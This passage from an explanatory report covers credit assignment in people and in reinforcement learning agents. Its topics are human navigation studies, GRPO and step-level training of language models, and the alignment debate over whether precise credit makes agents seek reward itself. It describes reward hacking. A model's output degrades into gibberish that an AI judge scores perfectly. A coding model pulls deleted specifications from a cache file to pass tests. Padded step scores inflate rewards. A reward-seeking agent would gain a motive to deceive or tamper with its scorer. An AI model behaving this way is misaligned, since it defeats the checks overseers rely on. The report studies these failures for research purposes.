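The researchers also chose the agents' settings differently. The equal-credit agent used the default memory settings from the IBL literature. TD learning has no such defaults, so the researchers ran 1,000 trials and kept the settings that reached the best target most often. Because they chose these settings for performance, the comparison is a poor test of whether TD learning can resemble people.

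In a supplementary exercise, Nguyen and colleagues fitted every agent to people's PMax instead. The TD agents' averages then came within 0.05 of people's in all four conditions, but the agents still started too low, especially in simple grids. Equal credit was still too high in complex grids, by 0.12 with the grid shown and 0.23 with it hidden. TD learning can thus match people's overall performance, though outcome-based credit better matches their early performance.

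Even a good match to the average curve would be limited evidence about individuals. If people switch abruptly from a poor route to a good one, but at different times, the average still rises smoothly.

### Why TD agents start worse and finish better

One-step TD learning passes value back slowly, as in the key example, so the agent learns little about the start of the route from its first success. The way the agents explored is another cause. The researchers gave every untried action a starting value of 0.4, which improved the performance of all the agents. For Q-learning in a simple grid, the first move into an empty cell produces a TD error of about −0.01, and the value of that move drops to 0.39. When the agent returns to the same place, an untried direction has a higher value, at 0.4. The agent therefore keeps trying new directions, crosses its own path and often runs out of steps.

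In the first ten episodes in simple grids, Q-learning made 0.47 revisits for every distinct cell it visited, and IBL-TD made 0.45. People made 0.01 with the grid shown and 0.12 with it hidden. The TD agents also visited more of the accessible cells per episode, about 20%, compared with 15% for people with the grid shown and 13% with it hidden.

That search helps the agent later. As value spreads back from the best target, discounting and the penalty for each move give short routes higher values than long ones, and the agent can improve a route piece by piece. When the equal-credit agent reaches a target, it stores the target's value without subtracting the penalties for its moves, so it values a 6-step route and a 30-step route equally. Once a winding route has succeeded, this agent tends to repeat it.

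In simple grids, the best target lay in a straight line from the start, so the difference between the rules is easy to see in the opening moves. The share of IBL-TD's episodes that began with four moves in one direction rose from 59% in the first ten episodes to 95% in the last ten. For equal credit, the share fell from 62% to 52%. For people who could see the grid, it rose from 70% to 94%.

Agents using equal credit found the shortest route more often in complex grids than in simple ones, while people showed the opposite pattern. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the agents learned a better way around the obstacle in the direct path by colliding with it.

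### Why people settle for near targets

At first, the TD agents went to the nearest lesser target about as often as people who could see the grid, in roughly 17% of episodes in simple grids and 20% in complex ones. By the last ten episodes, the agents went there in 0.3% of episodes or fewer. People who could see the grid still ended there in 6% of episodes in simple grids and 12% in complex ones, and people who couldn't see it did so in 13% and 28%.

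Nguyen and colleagues relate this to *satisficing*, Herbert Simon's term for accepting an option that is good enough. Searching further takes more steps, and the benefit is uncertain, particularly for someone who doesn't know how big the grid is. Participants received $1.50 whatever they scored and at most $3 more for points, so some may also have decided that a better target wasn't worth the effort.

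A TD agent can match people's average by discounting heavily and often moving at random, but this does not show that people were impatient or careless. For complex grids with the grid hidden, the best-fitting discount factor for Q-learning was 0.576, compared with 0.977 when the researchers tuned it for performance. Four extra moves reduce the best target's value to 11% (0.576⁴) at the fitted setting, but only to 91% at the tuned one. Ignoring the cost of moves, the fitted agent would therefore prefer a target four moves nearer even if it were worth only an eighth as much. The fitted agent also chose its move at random 31% of the time.

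The TD rule does not by itself make agents resist near targets. In *Effects of Decision Complexity in Goal-seeking Gridworlds*, Nguyen and Gonzalez (2020) ran untuned TD agents for 500 episodes in similar grids. They started with values of 0 instead of 0.4 and had a step size of 0.1 instead of more than 0.8. In complex grids, the TD agents reached the best target less often than the equal-credit agent did, and the researchers concluded that nearer targets were distracting the TD agents.

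### Credit, exploration and prior knowledge

A clean test of credit assignment would change only the credit rule. The closest comparison in this study is between equal credit and IBL-TD, which share a memory system and a rule for choosing actions. However, the IBL-TD agent tuned for simple grids also had a fifth as much memory noise and nearly twice the decay rate of the equal-credit agent. The similarity between IBL-TD and Q-learning is more informative. They have different memories and choose actions differently, yet their results were within 0.04 of each other on every measure in the table. This suggests that the TD rule and the tuning mattered more than the type of memory.

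People's good start may have had little to do with credit assignment. Someone who knows not to walk in circles will do better than a naive agent in the first episode, before there is any reward to assign credit for. People tended to walk straight from the beginning, and in simple grids this habit happened to lead towards the best target. Seeing the grid also helped. People doubled back about ten times as often when they could not see it, though still much less often than any agent.

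Veksler, Gray and Schoelles found similar evidence in another navigation experiment. Their model learned which things lie close together without needing any reward, and it matched people's behavior in early trials where reinforcement learning could not. This weakens the argument for equal credit, because equal credit fits people's behavior best in the early episodes, when prior knowledge also has the most influence.

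Nguyen and colleagues did not test an agent with an eligibility trace either, although Lehmann and colleagues had found evidence that people use one. A trace would remove one cause of the TD agents' slow start, so the study is evidence only against one-step TD learning as an account of how people begin a task.

### What resembling people costs

Fitting the agents to people also gives a rough measure of the trade-off between resembling people and performing well. In complex grids, the Q-learning agent tuned for performance reached the best target in 61% of episodes. Fitting it to people lowered this to 43% for the first experiment and 25% for the second. The equal-credit agent fell from 73% on its default settings to 60% and 47%. In simple grids when the layout was shown, where people did well, fitting did not lower Q-learning's success rate and lowered equal credit's by three percentage points.

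These drawbacks come from matching people's results as a whole, including their failure to search. A designer could copy only the useful habits, such as not doubling back, and keep the TD agent's wider search, but the study did not test this. Nguyen and colleagues are also interested in using a trained TD agent as a tutor that advises people when to explore.

### Later comparisons

Nobody appears to have repeated the full comparison with new participants or with deep reinforcement learning agents. *Predicting and Understanding Human Action Decisions* (Nguyen, Jamale and Gonzalez, 2024) used data from the same 400 people to test how well an equal-credit IBL model and two language models, Llama-3 70B and Mistral 7B, could predict a person's next episode. The IBL model was the most accurate over the first ten episodes. Over all 40, it correctly predicted which target a person would reach in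 69% of episodes in simple grids with the grid shown, the best result of the three. In complex grids with the grid hidden, it was correct in only 38%, against 60% for Mistral. The test included no TD model, so it can't show which credit rule best matches people.

*Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems Using Cognitive and Machine Models* (2023) compares IBL agents with deep reinforcement learning agents. In a task with random variation in the rewards, the IBL agents learned faster and coordinated better. The comparison measured performance, so it doesn't show which agents learn more like people.

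Newer work on people uses more flexible models. In *Hierarchical Instance-Based Learning for Decision Making from Delayed Feedback*, Malloy, Hagmann and Gonzalez (2025) propose a model that selects one of several smaller models to make decisions until an outcome arrives. They report that it predicts people's behavior best in their experiment on delayed feedback.

*Information uncertainty influences learning strategy from sequentially delayed rewards* (2026) compares an eligibility trace with a rule that uses separate prediction errors for an immediate reward and one two trials later. When feedback gave the 142 participants more information, their choices fitted the second rule better and they appeared to rely on it more. The credit rule that best describes people may therefore depend on how much information the feedback gives, and Nguyen and colleagues tested only one kind of feedback.

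## Outcome-only training of language models, and methods that add review

Equal credit fitted people's early episodes in the navigation task. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), most methods for training language models by reinforcement learning also use equal credit. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token is an action, and the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far.

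### How GRPO turns one score into credit

Shao and colleagues introduced group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) in 2024. For each task, such as a maths problem, the model produces a group of rollouts. A checker gives each rollout one score Rᵢ, for example 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average score μ and divides by the standard deviation σ, which measures how much the scores vary:

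Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ)/σ.

This is the rollout's advantage. Training makes every token in rollout i more likely if Aᵢ is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the size of Aᵢ. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that GRPO therefore distinguishes good attempts from bad ones, but not good steps from bad ones within an attempt.

GRPO uses the group average in place of a value function. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a value network and combines its TD errors using a setting λ, much like the one that controls an eligibility trace. This means PPO can give different tokens different credit even if the only reward comes at the end. But it is hard to learn accurate values for texts thousands of tokens long, and the extra network adds computation to training. A variant of GRPO called GRPO-λ restores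 something like an eligibility trace without adding a value network.

Some versions of GRPO don't divide by σ, because doing so gives extra weight to problems the model almost always or almost never solves.

### Three correct answers in a hundred

In October 2025, Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the episode *Andrej Karpathy*, that "reinforcement learning is terrible", although he thought everything before it was much worse. In his example, a model attempts a maths problem 100 times and gets the right answer three times. Training then reinforces every token in those three attempts, including any wrong turns the model took before it found the right method.

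In this case μ is 0.03 and σ is √(0.03 × 0.97), or about 0.1706. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.97/0.1706, or about +5.69, and each wrong one gets −0.03/0.1706, or about −0.18. The positive advantages total about +17.1 and the negative ones about −17.1, so they cancel.

Karpathy's example covers the wrong turn only in successful attempts. The model will also have taken that turn in some failed attempts, and training on those attempts makes it less likely. The table shows the total advantage for each of three habits, using invented counts.

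| Habit | Correct attempts with it (of 3) | Wrong attempts with it (of 97) | Net credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A step that usually leads to the answer | 3 | 10 | +15.3 |
| A filler phrase | 1 | 32 | +0.1 |
| A wrong turn from which the model can recover | 1 | 60 | −4.9 |

The filler phrase gets almost no net credit, like the idle steps in the key example. The wrong turn gets +5.69 in the one attempt that recovered from it, but loses more than that in total across the 60 that didn't recover. These sums are approximate because the size of an update also depends on the surrounding text and on how likely the token already was.

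A single group can still be misleading. Suppose a phrase appears in one in ten correct attempts and one in ten incorrect ones. In about 73% of groups like this one, none of the three correct attempts contains the phrase, and its net credit is about −1.7. In about 24%, one of them does, and the net is about +4.0. The average over many groups is zero, but almost every group gives the phrase positive or negative credit even though it is unrelated to the result.

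The error is therefore noise. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) describes GRPO's advantages as unbiased, meaning that on average they push the model towards higher expected reward. This holds because the model chooses each token partly at random, so many attempts amount to a randomised experiment on that choice. Karpathy also calls the signal noisy, but his statement that every wrong step in a successful attempt "will be upweighted" makes the error sound systematic.

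### How much of Karpathy's objection remains

Noise can still be a problem. *OPPO* (2026) notes that equal credit spreads the variance of the reward over every position, including those that had no effect on it. Solutions to hard competition problems can exceed 30,000 tokens, and in one software-engineering setup cited in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. The survey also describes an "echo trap", in which agents trained with GRPO began repeating themselves, for instance by calling the same tool with the same settings. It gives no reliable formula for how the noise grows with length. In one passage it estimates that the signal per action is roughly 100 times worse over 100 turns, but in another it says no such general multiplier holds.

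GRPO also learns nothing from a group in which every attempt gets the same score. If all 100 attempts fail, every advantage is zero, however close some of them came to succeeding.

Karpathy's comparison with people is strongest here. He says that a person would never make hundreds of attempts, and would review a solution after finding it to see which parts went well and what to do differently. Patel gives the example of an entrepreneur who finds out after ten years whether her business has succeeded, and who has learned a great deal from that one attempt. Under GRPO she would learn nothing, because the average of a group of one equals its only score.

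People may not always review their actions in this way. In the castle experiment, they redirected credit after a later clue, but equal credit is also a candidate model of how people begin an unfamiliar task. Karpathy's claim that people don't use reinforcement learning has an exception for motor skills such as throwing a ball. He doubts that they use it for problem-solving, which the experiments on choosing between a few options hardly address. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, disagrees even about intellectual tasks. His evidence is that he predicts people, himself included, better when he models them as reinforcement learners, which is suggestive at most.

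### The Bitter Lesson

Sutton, who developed TD learning, made the best-known argument against copying human methods. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argues that methods that build in human knowledge help at first but eventually lose to general methods that use more computation. His examples include chess and Go, where large-scale search and learning beat programs based on how experts think, and speech recognition, where statistical methods trained on data overtook models of words and the vocal tract.

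Applied to credit assignment, the argument supports making more attempts over reviewing them more cleverly. Averaging over four times as many groups halves the typical size of the noise. If computation keeps getting cheaper, a crude rule with no bias might beat an elaborate one that copies people's mistakes as well as their strengths. *Skip-Connected Policy Optimization for Implicit Advantage* (2026) also warns that assigning credit more finely can make training unstable, and that over long runs this instability may outweigh the benefits of finer credit.

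But the essay doesn't favour equal credit as such. Sutton's own TD learning divides credit more finely, and it is general because it learns its values from experience. A model that reviews its own attempts also uses computation, and its reviews may get better as models improve. The essay is a stronger argument against rules in which people write down what a good step looks like.

Karpathy is himself wary of biological models. He says today's systems are more like "ghosts" than animals, because they begin by imitating text and have no evolutionary history. Mowshowitz worries that appeals to how humans do things have become a crutch, though he thinks building something on similar principles to human review looks "super doable".

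*From Reasoning to Agentic* found no paper that systematically answers whether a fixed budget is better used for more attempts or for finer credit. The survey's author conjectures that finer credit becomes more worthwhile as tasks get longer. The gains reported for different methods can't be ranked against each other because the studies use different models, tasks and budgets, and only 10 of the 42 papers audited in full report repeated training runs.

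### Process supervision

Process supervision scores individual steps as well as, or instead of, the final result. In early versions, people marked each step by hand. Math-Shepherd (2024) automated this for mathematics by having a model continue from each step several times and marking the step correct if enough continuations reached the right answer. Researchers can then train a *process reward model* to predict these marks for new solutions.

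The same continuations can be used to estimate how much each step changed the chance of success. *OPPO* treats this change, which is the TD error without discounting, as the ideal credit. In the following invented example, a model that solves a problem 3% of the time takes a wrong turn but eventually succeeds. The example leaves out the division by σ in GRPO's credit.

| Part of the attempt | Chance of success before | Chance of success after | Step credit | GRPO credit |
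|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets up the equation | 0.03 | 0.05 | +0.02 | +0.97 |
| Takes a wrong turn | 0.05 | 0.01 | −0.04 | +0.97 |
| Finds the right substitution | 0.01 | 0.60 | +0.59 | +0.97 |
| Finishes the calculation | 0.60 | 1.00 | +0.40 | +0.97 |

The step credits add up to 0.97, the difference between the final reward and the chance of success at the start. The wrong turn gets negative credit even though the attempt succeeded, which is what Karpathy wants from review.

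VinePPO (2025) estimates values from continuations in this way and outperformed ordinary PPO on two sets of maths problems. With eight continuations at each of 20 steps, it needs 160 further partial attempts for every original one. GiGPO requires less computation. It finds states that several attempts in a group happened to reach and compares the actions that followed. It beat GRPO on simulated household tasks and online shopping, but it needs states that recur.

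Process supervision is harder for agents. Someone can check a line of algebra as soon as a model writes it, but the value of a search query depends on what the search returns. Restarting an agent halfway through a task can also mean rebuilding a browser session or a software environment, which takes seconds or minutes. AgentPRM (2025) avoids most of the restarts by training a value estimate with TD learning. It needed about an eighth as much data as a process reward model trained on continuations, but that comparison doesn't measure its gain over outcome-only training.

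Step scores also create a new way to earn reward without solving the problem. If the training target is their sum, a model can add safe but useless steps. Four steps scoring 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9 add up to 2.8, and six more at 0.9 raise the total to 8.2 without fixing the bad one. PURE (2025) uses the lowest score from each point onwards instead of the sum. The solution as a whole then counts as 0.1 with or without the padding. (Step-level approval also has uses in safety, which a later section takes up.)

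### Model judges

If no program can check a step, developers often use another language model to score it. That model receives the task, the solution so far and sometimes the correct answer, and its score becomes the reward.

Karpathy thinks this works for perhaps 10 or 20 training steps but not for 100 or 1,000. A judge has billions of parameters, and a model trained to maximise its scores will find inputs that the judge scores wrongly. He describes a training run on maths problems in which the reward suddenly jumped to a perfect score. The solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh". Nothing like this was in the judge's training data, and the judge gave it full marks.

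Developers can add "dhdhdhdh" to the judge's training data with a score of zero. Karpathy says the new judge will have other weaknesses, although repeating the process several times might make them harder to find. Mowshowitz doubts that fixing examples one at a time can work, and argues that developers need an automatic way to detect when a model is exploiting a weakness in the judge.

A judge that only divides up a reward from a separate check can do less damage than the one in Karpathy's story, which set the reward itself. *DRACO* (2026), a method for training agents over long tasks, scores steps against changing lists of criteria but keeps GRPO's overall reward and its comparison between attempts. If a program compares the final answer with the correct one, a wrong answer remains a failure however highly the judge scores the text. The judge could still credit the wrong step in a successful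 attempt.

Automatic checks also have weaknesses. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a coding model that had to rebuild features deleted from existing software, and whose reward depended on tests. In one case the model recovered part of the deleted code's specification from a leftover cache file. Better credit assignment would not have solved this problem, because the problem was what the tests rewarded.

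Judges have nevertheless improved training in some studies. TARL (2025) has a language model assess each turn of an agent's conversation, and reports a pass rate more than 6% higher than strong reinforcement learning baselines on a test of tool use. Its training also mixed in maths problems, so the judge may not account for all of the improvement. Another study scored turns with programs where the programs could check them and with a judge otherwise, which worked better than either method alone. The main drawbacks are an extra model call for each turn and the risk of bias, particularly if a model judges its own work.

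### Self-review after the outcome

Hübotter and colleagues came close to the review that Karpathy describes with a method called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). After an attempt, the model gets feedback such as an error message, or a successful attempt from the same group. It then goes back over its original answer with this feedback in view. The credit of each token is

Aₜ = ln(probability with feedback / probability without feedback).

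In one of their examples, the model had to write a Python function returning the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was not to include n. With that feedback, the model gave a lower probability to the code that set the upper limit and about the same probability to most other tokens. A token whose probability fell from 0.8 to 0.2 would get a credit of ln(0.2/0.8), or about −1.39, and a token whose probability didn't change would get 0.

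The researchers compared SDPO with a strengthened version of GRPO on 131 programming-contest questions, using the open model Qwen3-8B. GRPO raised accuracy from 27.9% to 41.2%, while SDPO raised it to 48.8% and needed a quarter as many generated answers to reach GRPO's final accuracy. Training used a random half of the tests that decided the final score, so the result mainly shows how well the model learned these particular questions.

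On held-out science and tool-use questions, where the only feedback was a successful attempt, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO averaged 66.6%. SDPO scored higher in seven of ten comparisons. The chemistry comparison for one of the two models accounted for about 70% of the total gain, so SDPO's typical advantage was smaller than its average advantage.

Some of SDPO's gain comes from having more information, because an error message contains more than a pass or fail. To separate this from the effect of finer credit, the researchers averaged SDPO's credits over each attempt, so that every token in it got the same credit, as in GRPO. This version still beat GRPO. Giving each position its own credit helped further, and scoring the alternative tokens at each position helped most.

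Rich feedback also lets a model learn from failed attempts alone. On programming questions that the original model almost never solved, SDPO needed about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling to reach the same probability of finding a solution. GRPO gets no learning signal from such a question until one attempt succeeds.

SDPO's answers were also less than a third as long on average. In one chemistry example, the GRPO-trained model wrote 5,549 tokens, including 25 uses of "Wait", and chose the wrong answer, while the SDPO-trained model answered correctly in 764 tokens. Hübotter and colleagues suggest that finer credit may explain the difference. This fits Karpathy's example, where equal credit neither encourages nor discourages a filler phrase on average. But counterfactual credit for the outcome would not remove harmless filler either, because the filler doesn't change the result.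 SDPO probably shortens answers because a model that has already seen a solution is less likely to write hesitations such as "Wait".

That is also a weakness, because SDPO rewards what the model would have written with the feedback in view, which may differ from what works without it. A model that has seen the solution might skip a check that it would otherwise need. Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that SDPO's credit is biased for this kind of reason, whereas GRPO's is not. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) proves that self-distillation of this type is not guaranteed to raise the average reward at each update, and that common versions can settle on a policy worse than the best available, partly because they correct each token separately. The paper's alternative, DistIL, carries disagreement about later tokens back to the earlier decisions that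 led to them.

The quality of the review also matters. SDPO helped larger models most and did worse than GRPO on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. When the reviewer changed in step with the model it was teaching, the best accuracy was 36.1%, and training eventually broke down. A reviewer that stayed fixed or changed slowly reached about 49% to 51%. Showing the reviewer its first attempt in the feedback also made it more likely to repeat the same result, and the trained model explored less. Karpathy similarly warns that if a model reflects on the same chapter ten times, each reflection looks reasonable but they are nearly all the same, and training on too many of them makes the model worse.

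The extra computation is small because rereading an answer is much faster than writing one. But the benefits for agents may be smaller than the programming results suggest. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (October 2026) found only modest improvements from plain self-distillation, and proposes that agents should also learn to predict how the environment responds. *SEED* (2026) turns finished attempts into short written skills and then trains the model to act on them without the text, which is closer to a person's resolution to do something differently next time.

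### Counterfactual and Shapley credit

Counterfactual credit depends on whether a different action would have changed the result, rather than on what the model would have written had it known more, as in self-review. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates this credit for selected parts of an agent's attempt. Its method, PROVER, runs new continuations from just before and just after a segment that may have been decisive. If 2 of 8 succeed from before it and 6 of 8 from after it, the segment's estimated credit is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. If the estimate is positive, PROVER adds it to the GRPO advantage of the tokens in that segment. Checking selected segments takes less computation than checking every step, but the agent must still be able to return to an earlier point in the task.

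Other methods use a language model to predict what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. C3 (2026) replaces a turn with a default action and has a model predict the rest of the attempt. This avoids restarting the environment, but the accuracy of the credit then depends on the accuracy of the prediction.

More data of the same kind can't always fix a bad prediction. *From Reasoning to Agentic* gives a proof, which the following example illustrates. An agent sometimes uses server A and sometimes server B, and succeeds every time. Perhaps A always works and B works only on the days the agent chooses it, or perhaps the reverse is true. The records are identical in both cases, but choosing A over B helps on average in the first case and hurts in the second. Only an experiment, or knowledge of something missing from the records, can show which is true. A person reviewing the same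 records would face the same difficulty.

Another approach needs less computation because it measures influence inside the model. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) estimates how much each token affects the probabilities of the model's possible final answers. It then shifts credit from the other tokens to the influential ones, keeping the total the same. SPRO (2025) measures how much less likely the correct answer becomes if a step is missing, and reports training 3.4 times as efficient as GRPO's. However, it compares each step with no step at all, when the model might instead have written a different step that worked just as well.

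Calculating Shapley credit exactly takes a lot of computation because it considers every combination of steps. With 20 steps there are 2²⁰, or just over a million, combinations. SCAR (2025) therefore samples some of them when it divides credit within a piece of reasoning. SHARP (2026) uses a similar calculation to divide credit among cooperating agents, and reports average improvements of 23.7% over single-agent baselines and 14.1% over multi-agent ones. Its training signal also includes a separate score for tool use, so the Shapley calculation may account for only part of the improvement.

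Li and colleagues' faster estimator calculates the credit of every action from one sampled combination, in time proportional to the length of the episode. It learned faster than earlier methods in artificial environments designed to make credit assignment difficult. Those environments have few enough states to list in a table, so the results are weak evidence about language models.

### Does any current model learn by review?

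Karpathy said in 2025 that "nothing in current LLMs" does the kind of review a person does, though he had seen research papers moving in that direction. His claim is no longer quite true, because Composer 2.5, a coding model that Cursor released in May 2026, learned partly from corrections to particular moments in its attempts.

Cursor gives the example of a model that calls a tool that doesn't exist, receives an error message, and then makes hundreds of valid calls, so the mistake hardly affects the final reward. In training, Cursor inserts a hint at the point of the mistake, such as a reminder of which tools are available. The hint lowers the probability of the wrong call and raises that of a valid one. Training then moves the model towards these new probabilities for that turn only, while ordinary reinforcement learning continues over the whole attempt. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*,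 an outside account, also describes text feedback working alongside the usual rewards.

This method, used in a commercial product, reviews actions after the event and assigns credit to a specific one, but it is narrower than what Karpathy described. Cursor used it for behaviours such as coding style and communication, and doesn't say whether people, a program or the model itself wrote the hints. A person reviewing a solution also has to find the mistake before correcting it.

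The benefit is also hard to judge, because Cursor reports that Composer 2.5 improved substantially on its predecessor but gives no separate result for the hints, and it also trained the model on 25 times as many synthetic tasks. TechTalks' *How Cursor’s Composer 2.5 uses self-distillation to beat the frontier LLMs* (2026) credits the training method for much of the model's success, but notes that the model still trailed the strongest models of the time on very complex tasks. Karpathy had asked for someone to show that review works in full generality at the scale of a leading laboratory. Composer 2.5 shows only that a company can use one form of review in a large training run.

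## Whether better credit assignment makes an agent pursue reward itself

The methods in the last section are meant to identify which actions earned a reward. Those actions come from an agent's plans and goals, and a learner precise enough to credit the goals might strengthen a goal of getting the reward itself. An agent with that goal would have a reason to deceive or tamper with whatever scores it. Alignment researchers have disagreed since at least 2022 about how likely better credit assignment is to produce this goal, and about whether people avoid pursuing reward itself only because their own credit assignment is poor.

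### Turner's argument

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that reinforcement learning agents will probably not come to want reward above all else. His example is a person eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, and credit assignment then strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it. These might include the thought that seeing friends will be fun, the knowledge that the pizza shop is nearby, and the routines for taking out a wallet and lifting a slice. Since none of these is about reward, the person becomes more likely to go for pizza with friends again without gaining any new interest in reward itself.

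Turner then considers a case where the person thought, before the first bite, that this pizza would activate their reward circuitry. Credit assignment would correctly credit that thought too, and in future the person would more often do things because they expected reward. Turner regards this as the most direct way for an agent to become a reward-seeker, because the agent already makes some decisions for the sake of reward and credit assignment leads it to make more. Even then, the person's ordinary thoughts about the shop and the food would receive some of the credit.

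He calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. His own example doesn't fit this test neatly. In a footnote, he guesses that most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure, unless they were very hungry. He doesn't think pleasure is the same thing as the brain's reward signal, but his guess suggests that people care at least a little about something close to reward.

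Turner also considers an agent that understands how its training works. A person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin, and the robot eventually realises that pressing the button changes its behaviour. If the robot pressed the button itself, it would learn to press it more and put away less rubbish. A robot that cares about putting rubbish away therefore has a reason to leave the button alone. Turner thinks that people usually avoid *wireheading* (stimulating their own reward system directly) for the same reason, since it would turn them into people who no longer cared about their dogs or friends.

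One apparent counterargument is the textbook proof that some reinforcement learning algorithms converge on the policy that earns the most reward. Turner replies that such proofs assume conditions that don't hold for an agent in the real world, such as trying every action, which would soon destroy the agent. Similarly, a person may never try cocaine, however rewarding it would be.

### When the score and the task come apart

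Another counterargument is that training keeps whatever earns the most reward, so it should favour agents that aim for reward. Turner answers that evolution selected for genetic fitness but produced people who mostly want other things. He adds that selecting for reward also selects for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours wanting the goal or wanting red objects just as much as wanting reward.

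That holds only while the reward matches the task, and one reply to the essay stresses that the two rarely match exactly. Suppose an agent in training writes 100 programs, and in five cases the tests are faulty and reject the correct program. An agent that aims to write correct programs earns at most 95 rewards, while one that aims to pass the tests can earn 100. The difference is small, but training acts on it repeatedly, so the critic expects training to favour the aim of passing the tests over time in an agent that understands its situation well.

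Turner answers that training changes an agent a little at a time, starting from what it already does. He expects the agent to acquire aims such as putting rubbish away before it can reason about reward. By the time it can, it will have reasons to protect those aims. This makes a reward-seeking agent less likely but doesn't rule it out, and Turner expects capable agents to care about reward as a weaker, secondary value.

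### Hubinger's question about human credit

The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger suggested, in an online exchange, that arguments based on the human case might depend on a flaw in human credit assignment. It seemed to him that the other person was assuming the brain can't tell which high-level goals produced an action, so it credits only thoughts directly related to the action. Hubinger found this plausible for people but guessed that it would be false of advanced AI systems. The other person denied making this assumption and asked by what mechanism better credit assignment would lead to a different result.

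Another commenter supplied one, warning that Hubinger had not endorsed it. In the story, a person can feel good either by staying at home and taking the most enjoyable drug available or by contacting a friend. The brain's reward equals the day's pleasure, but the feedback from solitary pleasures is badly wired and often gets lost, while the feedback from social ones always arrives. The commenter gave no figures, so those below are illustrative.

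| Strategy | Pleasure per day | Days on which credit arrives | Average credit per day | Credit per day if none were lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 10 | 30% | 3 | 10 |
| Friends | 6 | 100% | 6 | 6 |

The faulty wiring loses 70% of the credit for drugs, so friendship gets twice as much credit as drugs. With perfect wiring, drugs would get 300 units of credit over 30 days and friendship would get 180. Even with the faulty wiring, a drug that gave more than 20 units of pleasure a day would get more credit than friendship, which is how the commenter explains heroin.

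The story gives Hubinger's suggestion a slightly different mechanism from his own. In his version, credit doesn't reach high-level goals at all, so something else must shape them, whereas in the commenter's main example, credit reaches some goals more reliably than others. The commenter called the example totally made up, and no experiment described so far in this report shows either pattern in people.

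The drug's higher value also depends on leaving out its later harms. If each day's use eventually takes away 5 units of pleasure, a learner that traces those losses to the drug values it at 10 − 5 = 5, and friendship, at 6, ranks higher again. In this example, better structural credit assignment (identifying which goal produced the action) favours the drug, while better temporal credit assignment (identifying what the action led to later) favours friendship.

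The story also doesn't explain where a reward-seeking strategy comes from, because both strategies exist at the start. Full credit strengthens whichever brings more pleasure, so it would favour friends if they gave 12 units a day. The commenter acknowledged that strategies aimed at reward might not produce the most rewarding actions in many situations, or might need concepts that an agent is unlikely to develop.

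### Backpropagation and the brain

Hubinger's guess about AI is reasonable for neural networks trained by backpropagation, which can carry credit through any number of layers. Suppose the strength of a goal is an adjustable number g = 0.5, and the goal drives a tactic through a connection of weight w = 2. The tactic's strength is a = w × g = 1. If raising a slightly would improve the training objective at a rate of 3, the chain rule gives

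credit for g = 3 × w = 6, and credit for w = 3 × g = 1.5.

The goal gets credit in proportion to its influence on the tactic. If w were 0, the goal would not influence the tactic by this route and would get no credit, however active it had been.

Much less is known about structural credit in the brain. Dopamine cells send broadly similar signals to very many synapses. In a common model, each synapse combines that signal with a trace of its own recent activity, like the traces that Lehmann and colleagues compared with their behavioural results. The signal and trace indicate whether things went better than expected and whether the synapse was recently active, but not how much it contributed through the cells further along. In the example, a goal with w = 0 would get as much credit as an equally active goal with w = 2 on a single occasion. Over many occasions the difference could still emerge,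 because only the influential goal would vary with the reward.

Exact backpropagation would require each connection to receive a signal that depends on the strengths of the connections after it, and neuroscientists have found no mechanism in the brain that does this precisely. But the cortex has many feedback connections, and artificial networks can learn some tasks even when the feedback is only roughly right. The brain may therefore approximate backpropagation, though no one yet knows how closely.

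People can also credit their goals by thinking about them. Someone may realise that they took a job only to impress a parent, and weigh that motive differently next time. In the castle experiment, people used inference to redirect credit between objects. That is a much simpler case, but it makes it hard to claim that human credit always stops at the immediate action. Brain scans by Lamba and colleagues suggest that the precision of credit assignment varies between people and between settings. If imprecise credit protected people from pursuing reward itself, those who assign credit most precisely should be the most drawn to wireheading. This could be tested in principle, though Lamba's participants were investing a few dollars at a time.

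### Why an exact gradient can credit the wrong cause

In the simplest policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly in proportion to reward, the update from one episode is

R × (the sum over steps of the gradient of ln π(aₜ|sₜ)),

where π(aₜ|sₜ) is the probability the policy gave to the action it took. Backpropagation calculates the gradient exactly, but under equal credit R is the same for every step, including the three idle ones in the key example.

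Even with perfect temporal credit, the gradient measures the effect of small changes and can miss the effect of removing a motive. Suppose an agent has one motive to finish the task and another to get the reward. Each adds 4 to the score of the same action, and the probability of the action is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the total score. With neither motive, s = 0 and p = 0.5. With both, s = 8 and p is about 0.9997, so the motives are jointly responsible for making the action almost certain. But because the action is already almost certain, the gradient of ln p with respect to each motive's contribution is only 1 − p, or about 0.0003, and each motive gets almost no credit.

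Exact credit assignment gives two aims the same credit when both push towards the same action, and nothing in that episode shows which one the designers wanted. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a well-known case in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. Running right had led to the coin in training, so exact gradients did not help distinguish the two aims.

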